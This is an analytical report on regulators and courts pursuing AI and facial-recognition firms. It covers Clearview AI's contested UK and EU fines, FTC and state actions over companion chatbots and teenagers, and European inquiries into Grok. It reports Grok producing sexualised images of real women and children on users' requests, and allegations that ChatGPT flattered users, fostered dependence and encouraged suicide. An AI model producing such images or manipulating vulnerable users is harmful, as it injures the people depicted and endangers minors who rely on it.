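British judges have examined these arguments at length because Clearview appealed in Britain. Castro-Edwards explains in *Clearview AI Inc wins appeal against £7.5m Information Commissioner's Office fine* that the ICO, Britain's data protection authority, had investigated the company jointly with its Australian counterpart. The ICO planned to fine Clearview just over £17 million but reduced the amount to about £7.5 million, according to Daily Research News Online's *ICO Appeal Overturns Clearview GDPR Decision* (2025). In May 2022 it issued the fine and ordered Clearview to delete British residents' data.

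Clearview won at the First-tier Tribunal in October 2023, though the decision, *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023), rejected much of its case. The tribunal reasoned that a description of behaviour includes a verb, such as driving a car or smoking, whereas height and hair colour are characteristics. Sample search results revealed people's relationships, jobs, drinking habits and arrests, so the tribunal concluded that a police force using such results to find a suspect was monitoring behaviour.

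The tribunal didn't think Clearview itself was monitoring anyone, because the company sorted faces by a mathematical process that took no account of what people were doing. But Clearview's work was so closely connected to its customers' monitoring that it was "related to" that monitoring. Otherwise, companies could avoid the law by splitting data collection and monitoring between two firms.

Clearview won at the First-tier Tribunal because its customers were foreign governments. The GDPR excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the tribunal decided that this exclusion covered both the governments' work and Clearview's work for them. It barely explained why the exclusion should extend to a private supplier. Clearview's lawyer later confirmed that the company hadn't argued that its own processing fell under the exclusion, and had instead made its point about foreign governments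 under Article 3(2).

The ICO appealed, and the Upper Tribunal overturned the decision in October 2025. It held that the exclusion covers only the powers that EU countries kept when they joined, such as national security. The exclusion doesn't cover foreign governments, which international law protects separately. Everyone agreed that the ICO couldn't regulate a foreign police force, but the tribunal found no legal basis for extending that protection to Clearview, a private company that sells a service to its customers.

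The tribunal also took a wider view of monitoring. It reasoned that a hotel that records its lobby with a camera is monitoring its guests even if nobody watches the recording, because the recording is there in case someone needs it. Clearview's database likewise contains details of people's work, relationships and arrests before any officer searches for them. The charity Privacy International's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* notes with approval that Clearview's own activities therefore involve behavioural monitoring.

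Clearview's lawyer, Anya Proops, conceded that the company would be in "grave difficulty" if the case were decided on the ordinary meaning of the words. She argued that judges should read a law as narrowly as possible when it applies abroad, because claiming authority over people in another country is disrespectful to that country and usually futile. She relied on a 2021 case in which the Serious Fraud Office had ordered the American company KBR to hand over documents held outside Britain, and the Supreme Court ruled that the statute didn't give it that power. The Upper Tribunal replied that the fraud statute doesn't mention foreign companies, whereas the GDPR expressly covers them.

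The judges were probably right about the exclusion, because under the earlier ruling a private company could avoid European privacy law by selling only to foreign governments. The judges' definition of monitoring is easier to dispute. An ordinary web search engine also collects and sorts pages that show what people do, and its users can build a profile of someone from the results. Clearview's sorting by face makes it far better at tracking a person, but it isn't obvious what the definition excludes.

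The regulator's case also has a factual weakness. The First-tier Tribunal accepted that a police force in Panama or Brazil is unlikely to find many people in Britain, but it inferred that some searches must do so. Clearview objected that there was no evidence of any. The lack of evidence matters less if Clearview is itself monitoring everyone in its database.

The definition could also affect developers of language models. A developer with no European office or users might still train on Europeans' posts. It could argue that this isn't monitoring because, unlike Clearview, it doesn't arrange the data by person. The ruling doesn't settle whether such training counts as monitoring.

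The judges also didn't decide whether Clearview had broken privacy law. They sent that question back to the First-tier Tribunal, but in December 2025 Clearview got permission to take the dispute over jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The court heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that the issues are whether Clearview monitors people itself, whether its work is related to its customers' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. Privacy International, which is supporting the ICO, argues that Clearview must lose if it monitors people itself, because it doesn't claim immunity for its own activities.

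As of December 2026, more than four years after the fine, the court doesn't appear to have given judgment, and no British court has considered whether Clearview deserved to be fined.

The deletion order may worry Clearview more than the fine does. The company argues that having to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This is at least plausible because, by its own estimate, only about 2% of its images came with data on where they were taken, so it would struggle to tell which faces belong to people in Britain.

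### Five fines

Privacy groups had coordinated their complaints about Clearview across several countries, as Euronews' *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview* (2021) reported. The authorities reached similar conclusions:

| Authority and date | Questions and answers | Fine | Order | Known payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, February 2022 | Asked about the service after complaints; Clearview denied that the GDPR applied | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Italy | None |
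| Britain, May 2022 | Investigated jointly with Australia; Clearview disputed jurisdiction and appealed | £7.55 million (€9 million) | Stop collecting and delete British residents' data | None; appeal pending |
| Greece, July 2022 | Examined a complaint about access to personal data; Clearview denied that the GDPR applied | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Greece | None |
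| France, October 2022 | Sent a questionnaire, then a formal notice; Clearview answered part of the questionnaire and ignored the notice | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in April 2023 | Stop collecting without a legal basis and delete data on people in France | None |
| Netherlands, September 2024 | Examined the database and unanswered requests for access; Clearview lodged no objection to the decision | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for continued violations | End the violations | None |

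### The French escalation

The French authority, the CNIL, first sent Clearview a questionnaire, which the company answered only in part. In November 2021 it sent a formal notice giving Clearview two months to stop collecting photos of people in France without a legal basis and to delete those it had. Clearview didn't reply, although a company that complies with such a notice can usually avoid a fine.

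On 17 October 2022 the CNIL fined Clearview €20 million, which the law firm Willkie's *France imposes overdue GDPR penalty payment of €5.2 million upon Clearview AI* (2023) describes as the maximum. The alternative cap, 4% of turnover, would be lower for a company of Clearview's size. One of the violations was Clearview's failure to cooperate, so the fine was partly for leaving the CNIL's questions unanswered.

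The CNIL also turned its earlier notice into a binding order with another two-month deadline. After that, Clearview would owe €100,000 for each day of delay, according to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*. The company sent no proof that it had complied. On 13 April 2023 the CNIL therefore added a penalty of €5.2 million, as EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023) records.

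That sum covers 52 days of delay. The CNIL isn't known to have billed Clearview for any later period, although a daily penalty is supposed to keep growing until the company complies. There may have been little point in adding to a debt the CNIL couldn't collect.

A ban like the one Italy imposed on ChatGPT doesn't work on Clearview, because the company has no European users to lose. It also has no app in European stores that a regulator could ask Apple or Google to remove.

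### Why the fines are hard to collect

An authority can collect an unpaid fine from a company's bank accounts, property or customers' payments in the authority's own country. Clearview has none of these in the countries that fined it, so authorities there would need an American court's help. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, and state laws on recognising foreign money judgments generally exclude fines. The GDPR requires European authorities to develop cooperation with other countries on enforcement, but the EU has no treaty with the United States for collecting privacy fines.

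PLC Magazine's *UK GDPR extraterritoriality* (2023) concludes that pursuing a foreign company with no British establishment will be difficult unless, like Clearview, the company takes part in the proceedings. Clearview had a good reason to take part in Britain because it had a real chance of winning there. If it loses, the ICO will still have to find a way to collect the fine.

Regulators can stop pursuing a company even after their decision is final. In 2021, Australia's privacy regulator ordered Clearview to delete Australians' data, and the company later dropped its appeal. In August 2024, the privacy commissioner announced that further action wasn't warranted, without having established that Clearview had obeyed the order.

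### Directors and prosecutors

When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, it acknowledged that earlier fines hadn't changed Clearview's behaviour and said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, argued that directors are liable if they know about a violation and have the power to stop it but don't. Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable.

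A fine on a director who lives in the United States would be about as hard to collect as one on the company. The threat is stronger for a director who owns property in Europe or might want to work there later. As of December 2026, the Dutch authority isn't known to have fined a director.

Austria's data protection authority found in 2023 that Clearview had processed a complainant's data unlawfully, but didn't fine the company. In October 2025 Noyb, the privacy group that also opposed Meta's training plans, filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. EU countries can set criminal penalties for GDPR violations, and Austria punishes some deliberate misuse of personal data with up to a year in prison.

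Criminal law could restrict where Clearview's managers travel, which a fine on the company can't do. But a complaint is only a request for prosecutors to investigate, and they aren't known to have charged anyone. Prosecutors would also have to prove intent, and the managers could point out that a British tribunal agreed in 2023 that the law didn't cover their company.

### The settlement in Illinois

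Clearview has been more accommodating in the United States, where it has its headquarters, its money and most of its business. An Illinois law requires companies to get people's consent before collecting scans of their faces, and lets individuals sue for damages. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under this law in 2020, and Clearview settled in May 2022, the same month Britain fined it.

Clearview agreed not to sell access to its face database to most private companies in the United States. It also agreed not to offer access in Illinois for five years, including to the state's police forces, and to let Illinois residents block their faces from searches.

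The company then took technical steps that it hasn't taken for any European country. According to the Upper Tribunal, it blocked searches of photos whose location data placed them in Illinois. It also stopped creating face data from images on servers with Illinois IP addresses or on websites with words such as "Chicago" in their URLs. These measures are crude, since most photos carry no location data and many residents appear on websites based elsewhere. But they show that Clearview can exclude at least some of a region's photos.

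Getting money from Clearview has been harder, even in the United States. In a separate class action, people whose photos Clearview had collected agreed to accept a 23% stake in the company because it couldn't afford a large cash payment. The stake was worth about $52 million at the time, which valued the company at roughly $225 million. Clearview's European fines total about half that valuation, so it might be unable to pay them all even if it accepted them.

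In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the class settlement (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*). The judges objected that nobody representing the nationwide class had signalled agreement to such "meager" benefits (Law360, *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*). The ruling doesn't affect the 2022 settlement, whose sales restrictions didn't depend on Clearview having cash.

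### What Clearview lost

Clearview has lost the European market because of its refusal. Police forces in several EU countries had tried the service by early 2020, and regulators could act against those customers even when they couldn't reach Clearview. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police for using the service. The risk of such a fine makes the product hard to sell to any European force, whatever the courts decide about Clearview.

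The company also can't easily return to Europe. If it opened an office in Paris or took payments from a Dutch customer, the authorities would have assets to seize. Any business that bought Clearview to expand into Europe would have to deal with the unpaid fines and the deletion orders. The amount of lost revenue is unknown and may be modest, since Clearview built its business mainly by selling to American police forces.

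Clearview's absence from Europe has helped people there less than an effective deletion order would, because their photos can still appear in searches by police elsewhere. Clearview used to let British residents ask it to stop using their images, but it no longer offered that option by the time of the 2023 ruling.

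## Questions about chatbots and children from the FTC and US states

In September 2025, the FTC questioned seven companies about chatbots. All seven are American, so defying the FTC would have been much riskier for them than defying European regulators was for Clearview, which had nothing in Europe for the regulators to seize.

On 11 September the FTC announced 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta (which owns Instagram), OpenAI, Snap and xAI. These orders compel the companies to answer questions for a study. The FTC (2025) asked how they test chatbots that act as companions, and how they protect children and teenagers who may come to trust a chatbot as they would a friend.

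Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where users create characters with distinct personalities and chat with them. The FTC's definition of companion products is broad enough to include ChatGPT too. It covers any generative AI program that can simulate human conversation, for example by offering emotional support, educational advice or entertainment.

### What the FTC asked

The companies had 45 days to answer, until about 26 October. An official of each company had to swear to the answers. The questions covered the period from January 2022 until the company finished complying, so a company could report any changes it made to its product in the meantime.

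For each version of a chatbot, the FTC asked what harms the company had tested for before release, what results it required, and the job title of whoever approved the launch. It also asked for every safeguard the company had considered and why it had rejected any of them. A company that had rejected a time limit for teenagers because it would reduce use would have to say so in writing, under oath.

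On age limits, the FTC asked how the companies checked users' ages, which methods they had rejected and why, and what they did when a user's messages suggested that the user was a child. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a US law, requires companies to get a parent's consent before knowingly collecting personal information from a child under 13.

The FTC asked for each product's monthly revenue, broken down by source and age group, and for any plans to make chats longer or more frequent. It also asked how many minutes a day people spent with each chatbot, at the median and at the 75th and 95th percentiles. The upper percentiles are important because a chatbot might do most of its harm to a small number of heavy users, whose usage an average would hide.

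The companies also had to count their complaints each month by topic and age group, and to report how many suggested that a user was under 13. The FTC asked for copies of the complaints without identifying details, and for all documents about concerns that employees had raised. It also asked how each company decided what to allow in sexual conversations, and how common such conversations were with minors.

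As of December 2026, almost 15 months after the orders, the FTC doesn't appear to have published a report or brought a case based on the study. None of the seven companies is known to have contested its order. The partnership study took about a year, so this one is somewhat late. The FTC has promised to report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymously, so even if it publishes a report, parents may not learn which chatbot had which problem.

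### Product changes around the orders

Several companies changed their chatbots in the months around the orders, but the FTC was only one of the sources of pressure on them.

| Date | Pressure | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A mother sues Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son | |
| 18 August 2025 | Texas announces demands to Character.AI and Meta | |
| 26 August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sue OpenAI | |
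| Early September 2025 | | Meta and OpenAI announce limits on how their chatbots discuss suicide; OpenAI promises parental controls |
| 11 September 2025 | The FTC announces its orders | |
| Late September 2025 | | OpenAI releases parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243, a law on companion chatbots | |
| About 26 October 2025 | Answers to the FTC fall due | |
| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |
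| August 2026 | | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |

OpenAI almost certainly didn't decide to build parental controls because of the FTC's orders. The company promised them on 2 September, nine days before the orders and a week after the Raine lawsuit. The limits on discussing suicide also came before the orders, as Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry* noted when the FTC announced its study. OpenAI may have finished the controls sooner because it would have to describe them under oath, but the lawsuit is a simpler explanation.

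Character.AI's decision is harder to explain. It came three days after the answers were due, and the company called the changes "extraordinary steps", according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Its announcement mentioned questions from regulators as well as news reports. The mention of regulators is better evidence of their influence than timing alone, but the company didn't say which regulators it meant, and Texas had questioned it too. The company also had a reason to credit regulators rather than the families suing it, since crediting the families might have looked like an admission.

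The lawsuits probably threatened Character.AI more than a study did. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. California's new law added to the risk by letting individuals sue without waiting for a regulator. The law doesn't require companies to bar minors from open-ended chat, as Character.AI did.

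All seven companies received the same questions at the same time, but only Character.AI is known to have ended open-ended chat for minors that autumn. This suggests that the orders were not the main cause, since the other companies had the same reason to act. Unlike them, Character.AI had companion chat as its core business and had been fighting a lawsuit over a teenager's death for a year. The comparison is rough and doesn't rule out some effect from the orders, because a small company with one product may take an FTC inquiry more seriously than Alphabet does.

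The best evidence would be internal messages from the weeks when executives made these decisions. The FTC may have some of them, since it asked for documents on the safeguards each company considered. Without seeing them, outsiders can say only that the orders probably added to the pressure on Character.AI and had little to do with OpenAI's parental controls.

It is also unclear how much the changes helped. A parent can use OpenAI's controls only after linking a teenager's account to their own, which OpenAI doesn't require. Even then, OpenAI alerts the parent only in "limited situations", according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). Character.AI went further and removed the risky activity for any user it identified as a minor, but the effect depends on how well the company can tell who is under 18.

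### Demands from the states

State attorneys general began asking similar questions before the FTC did. In August 2025 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, announced civil investigative demands (CIDs) to Character.AI and Meta over chatbots that presented themselves as sources of mental health care. Three weeks later the FTC asked about characters "presented as licensed professionals". Neither company's answers to Texas are public.

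In June 2026, 42 attorneys general jointly began the largest state investigation of OpenAI. On 12 June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed documents on advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and how OpenAI keeps users engaged, according to The Next Web (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was cooperating and intended to "engage constructively" with the states. Sam Altman had made a similar promise to the FTC in 2023. The coalition hasn't announced any findings.

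Florida had already sued OpenAI on 1 June, becoming the first state to do so, and it named Altman as a defendant too. The state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it could encourage suicide, help people plan violence and give false medical advice. The Florida Attorney General is also conducting a criminal investigation, which prosecutors opened after reading the ChatGPT logs of the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

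### Where Florida got its evidence

An attorney general who has investigated a company might be expected to build the case on documents from its files. Florida's complaint does quote a lot of internal material, but it doesn't attribute any of it to a subpoena or other demand. The material comes from other people's lawsuits and from journalists:

- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept a diary that became evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Florida quotes an entry in which he asked himself, "Financially what will take me to $1B?", to argue that OpenAI put profit before safety.
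- Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the board memos accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Florida cites his deposition in a private lawsuit, which someone posted online.
- Jan Leike, who led a safety team, emailed the board that the company was putting products and revenue first. Florida took this from a *New Yorker* article based on interviews with more than a hundred people.
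- Employees told reporters that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to launch before a Google product. Florida alleges that such testing needed months, and it links this model to Adam Raine's death and several others.

The complaint cites a lawsuit by a victim's widow even for the ChatGPT messages from the university shooting, although Florida's prosecutors had reviewed the gunman's logs. The attorney general may be holding back evidence for the criminal case. The complaint also formally claims "personal knowledge" only of OpenAI's and Altman's public statements. It makes all its other allegations "upon information and belief", a common legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes but hasn't yet proved.

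Florida uses the internal material mainly to show what OpenAI knew. Under the state's consumer law, a court can impose up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Documents about Altman's honesty or Brockman's ambitions are only indirect evidence of this, because they don't show what OpenAI knew about the risk to a 16-year-old who talks to ChatGPT about suicide.

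The gap is clearest in the claim about children's data. Because Florida relies on COPPA's standard, it needs to show that OpenAI had actual knowledge of users under 13. It infers this from "widespread reporting" that young children use ChatGPT. The FTC had asked OpenAI for the number of complaints indicating that a user might be under 13. Several thousand such complaints would be far stronger evidence than any newspaper article, while a number near zero would help OpenAI. Florida can now request the figure through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

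### Eight more states sue

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits and share lawyers, and that the complaints contain long identical passages. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

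The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming, especially to parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to flatter users and imitate human feelings so that people would depend on it. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

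Bernard and Hendrix describe evidence much like Florida's: warnings from whistleblowers and other insiders, and OpenAI's own public admissions. One or more of the eight states may still have sent OpenAI a demand. Iowa was investigating the company while preparing for a possible lawsuit. Its chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, recommended hiring a private law firm for the investigation and "any resulting litigation" on a contingent fee, which depends on what the state wins. A contingent fee lets a small state take on a rich company but also gives the lawyers a reason to prefer a large payment over safety measures.

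*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, in a settlement with nearly every state. The settlement gave the lawyers a recent example of how much such cases can be worth.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered the eight suits by pointing to its safeguards, including parental controls, reminders to take breaks and model settings for younger users. It said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, but acknowledged that no system is perfect. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average.

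These figures are reassuring about the typical teenager, but parents can learn little from them about those most at risk. A teenager can use ChatGPT for homework and also confide in it at night. The average could be 15 minutes even if a small group spent many hours a day, and OpenAI didn't publish the 95th percentile that the FTC had asked for.

OpenAI also called for "pragmatic AI policies that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". There is a good argument for this, because a judgment against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, and a teenager who dislikes its restrictions can easily switch to another chatbot. Nine state courts could also each order different changes. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, and Ambrose (2026) warns in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that the resulting patchwork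 of laws could complicate compliance without protecting children much.

The states' main accusation is that OpenAI misled its customers, which consumer law already forbids every company from doing. Uniform rules for the industry could prevent future harm, but they wouldn't settle whether OpenAI's past statements about safety were true. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in seeing its rivals bound by any rules it has to follow. Meta had the same interest when it urged competitors to adopt similar measures soon after its settlement.

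### Character.AI's data in bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company offered for sale its models, training data and users' conversations, including those of 2.1 million minors. More than 40 attorneys general objected to the terms of the auction, due on 1 December.

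The closest thing to internal records in the states' public filings on chatbots comes from this dispute. To show how many people the sale could affect, the attorneys general told the court that people had created more than 21.6 million accounts in the United States, according to the company's own records. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they took the number from a complaint by Kentucky. It isn't clear whether Kentucky obtained those records through a demand.

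Two consumer groups tested Character.AI and found a chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised that anything a user shared would stay "just between you and me". The attorneys general also cited this test in their filing, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. Jones argues that the judge should pause the sale until it is clear how the company built its models and whether it had the right to use the data in them.

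The FTC had asked Character Technologies about both subjects more than a year earlier. Its order covered the data behind each model, what the company used people's conversations for, and any sale of that information to others. If the company answered in full, the FTC already has much of what the states want to know. Federal law lets the FTC share such answers with state law enforcers in confidence, but it isn't known to have done so.

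## Grok and the European investigations of sexualised images

In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok, the chatbot built into the platform by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photos. They could tag Grok's account under someone's post and describe the change they wanted, and Grok would post the altered picture as a public reply. Many of the pictures showed women, and some showed children.

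*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample, so presenting it as a minimum is too confident. But even a small fraction of that number would be a grave failure.

By mid-February 2026 the European Commission, two British regulators, Ireland's DPC and French prosecutors were all investigating, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had temporarily blocked Grok. As of December 2026, none of the European investigations is known to have produced a decision about the images.

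### The Commission's powers under the DSA

The DSA puts the Commission in charge of online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Its main powers, roughly in order of severity, are:

- Request for information: the Commission can ask by letter or by formal decision. A false or misleading answer to either can bring a fine of up to 1% of worldwide annual turnover, but silence is punishable only after a formal decision.
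- Preservation order: the company must keep certain documents, but doesn't have to hand them over yet.
- Formal proceedings: the Commission announces that it suspects a breach. It can go on asking questions, and it can also interview people and inspect the company's premises.
- Interim measures: if users face urgent and serious harm, the Commission can order temporary changes before the case ends. It needs initial evidence of a breach.
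- Fine: the maximum is 6% of worldwide turnover, and the company must first have a chance to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

The Commission had reportedly sent X questions about Grok in 2025, after the chatbot posted antisemitic material. Its first public legal step over the sexualised images came on 8 January 2026, when it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data on Grok until the end of the year. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, explained the order as "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them", according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. Digital Watch's *EU instructs X to keep all Grok chatbot records* describes a similar order from January 2025, which covered X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see.

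The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January to investigate whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is also examining whether X sent it a risk assessment before launching Grok features that could seriously change those risks. The DSA requires that assessment even if nobody asks for it. The Commission knows what X sent, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's account of this.

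X has also written three annual risk reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. In one, X called child abuse images a "highly adversarial area" but classed their spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have covered Grok because each of its three versions is either part of X or a related system. X could object that Grok is a separate service from another company, but Vergnolle seems right at least about the Grok account that replied to posts on X, where the scandal began.

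The Commission isn't known to have ordered interim measures. X had already restricted the image tool by 26 January, which made it harder to argue that the matter was urgent. The preservation order expires at the end of December 2026 unless the Commission extends it, and the case is still open.

Vergnolle argues that if the Commission can't enforce the DSA over child abuse images, which are plainly illegal, it will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. Vergnolle also questions whether the EU needed its new ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in the first week of December, when it could have enforced existing law more vigorously. But the ban applies to AI tools, including those that aren't part of a social network, while the DSA case concerns X's conduct as a platform.

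### Other authorities and the same images

| Authority | Main dates | What it demanded | What X or xAI did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Contacted X on 5 January 2026; opened an investigation on 12 January | An explanation by 9 January, then answers to binding requests | Replied by the deadline; later fixed an age gate | Investigation open but narrower |
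| ICO, Britain's data protection authority | Had contacted both companies by 7 January; opened investigations on 3 February | Urgent information about the reports | Replies not public | No published findings |
| Irish DPC | In contact with X from January; announced an inquiry on 17 February | Evidence that X followed the GDPR | Replies not public | No announced decision |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | An explanation and safeguards | Promised safeguards in writing | Access restored on 1 February, with conditions |
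| Malaysia | Sent notices, then blocked Grok on 11 January | Effective safeguards | At first relied mainly on users' reports of bad images, then added safeguards | Access restored on 23 January |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok in mid-January | Safeguards, especially for children | Promised to change the tool | Access restored later in January |
| Paris prosecutors | Asked for X's algorithm in July 2025; searched its office on 3 February 2026 | The algorithm, then interviews with executives | Refused the algorithm; Musk didn't attend | Investigating judges in charge since May |

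X's first explanation didn't satisfy Ofcom, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Ofcom (2026) sent X legally binding requests for information in the week after it opened its investigation, and more followed. X can expect a fine if its answers are inaccurate, incomplete or late.

Ofcom could not ask the same questions about Grok's own app and website. The Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and services where users share material with each other. If someone makes an image in a private chat with a bot that doesn't search the web to produce it, the Act generally applies only if the image is pornographic, and then requires only an age check. Ofcom therefore investigated X and not xAI, though it kept demanding answers from xAI about the risks of Grok's app and website.

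The ICO could investigate more widely, because a photo of a recognisable person is personal data and privacy law covers any company that uses it. The ICO (2026) opened investigations into X and xAI, and is looking at Grok's design as well as its use. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining whether X had a legal basis for using people's data this way, whether it built in data protection from the start, and whether it carried out an impact assessment. The commission had already taken X to court in 2024 over the data used to train Grok.

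Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that Ofcom found a fault in X's age gate, which in some circumstances let accounts see pornography without proof that the user was an adult. X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then paused its investigation of X's duties to children, without making any finding on them, to concentrate on illegal content. By 14 October 2026, nine months after opening the investigation, it had not issued a provisional decision, but it planned another update before the end of the year.

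American states have gone to court faster. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January 2026. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, and its subsidiary X Corp. The states accuse the companies of choosing weak safeguards to attract users to a lagging product, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a summary of a report in *Wired*. They also allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the American clearing house for child abuse cases, which could not act on 90% of them.

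### The French criminal investigation

The French case began a year before the sexualised images appeared. In January 2025, the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office received two complaints about X, including one from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament who suspected that X's algorithm was biased. On 19 July, prosecutors asked X for access to its recommendation algorithm.

X refused two days later. It said prosecutors also wanted real-time data and that it had a legal right to refuse. Prosecutors replied that they had asked only for the algorithm and had offered a secure channel so investigators could examine it confidentially. ThePrint's *X says it won’t cooperate with ‘politically motivated’ French probe* reports that refusing a judicial request in France can lead to anything from a fine to an obstruction charge. X isn't known to have faced either for this refusal.

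The investigation widened in November 2025 to posts in which Grok denied the Holocaust, which is a crime in France, and then to the sexual images. On 3 February 2026, prosecutors and the gendarmerie's cyber unit searched X's Paris office, with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. Prosecutors also summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, and called employees as witnesses. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) described its approach as "constructive" and said the interviews would let the executives explain how they planned to comply with French law.

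Musk did not appear before the French authorities. *Musk Snubs French Authorities* (Uren, 2026) notes that they had put direct pressure on a technology executive once before, when they arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, in 2024. A few weeks later, Telegram began giving authorities more information about suspected criminals. But police arrested Durov at an airport near Paris, and Musk can stay away from France.

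French prosecutors also needed American help, because X and xAI have their headquarters in the United States. In March they told the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, that someone might have deliberately provoked the controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing. They have published no evidence for this, and a scandal that led three countries to block the product seems unlikely to impress investors.

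The Justice Department refused to help. Its letter accused France of trying to "entangle the United States in a politically charged criminal proceeding", according to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity”* (Petrequin, 2026).

On 6 May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers. They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and its holding company under formal investigation, a stage at which judges tell suspects what offences they may have committed. If a suspect ignores a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing the suspect under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

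The judges aren't known to have done this. Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the cybercrime unit, was still calling for it in a book published in September, according to *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026), which appeared shortly before the book.

### X's objections

X argues that the French case is political. In 2025 it accused prosecutors of distorting the law to restrict free speech, and it objected to their use of organised crime powers, which can let police tap employees' devices. It also complained that its data would go to two researchers openly hostile to it. One of them, Maziyar Panahi, denied any part in the investigation and said he was named by mistake. The Standard's *Elon Musk snubs Paris prosecutors' summons over X and Grok* reports that X later called the search of its office an "abusive judicial act".

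Musk has made a similar argument about Britain, accusing Grok's critics of wanting an "excuse for censorship" (Ars Technica, *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*).

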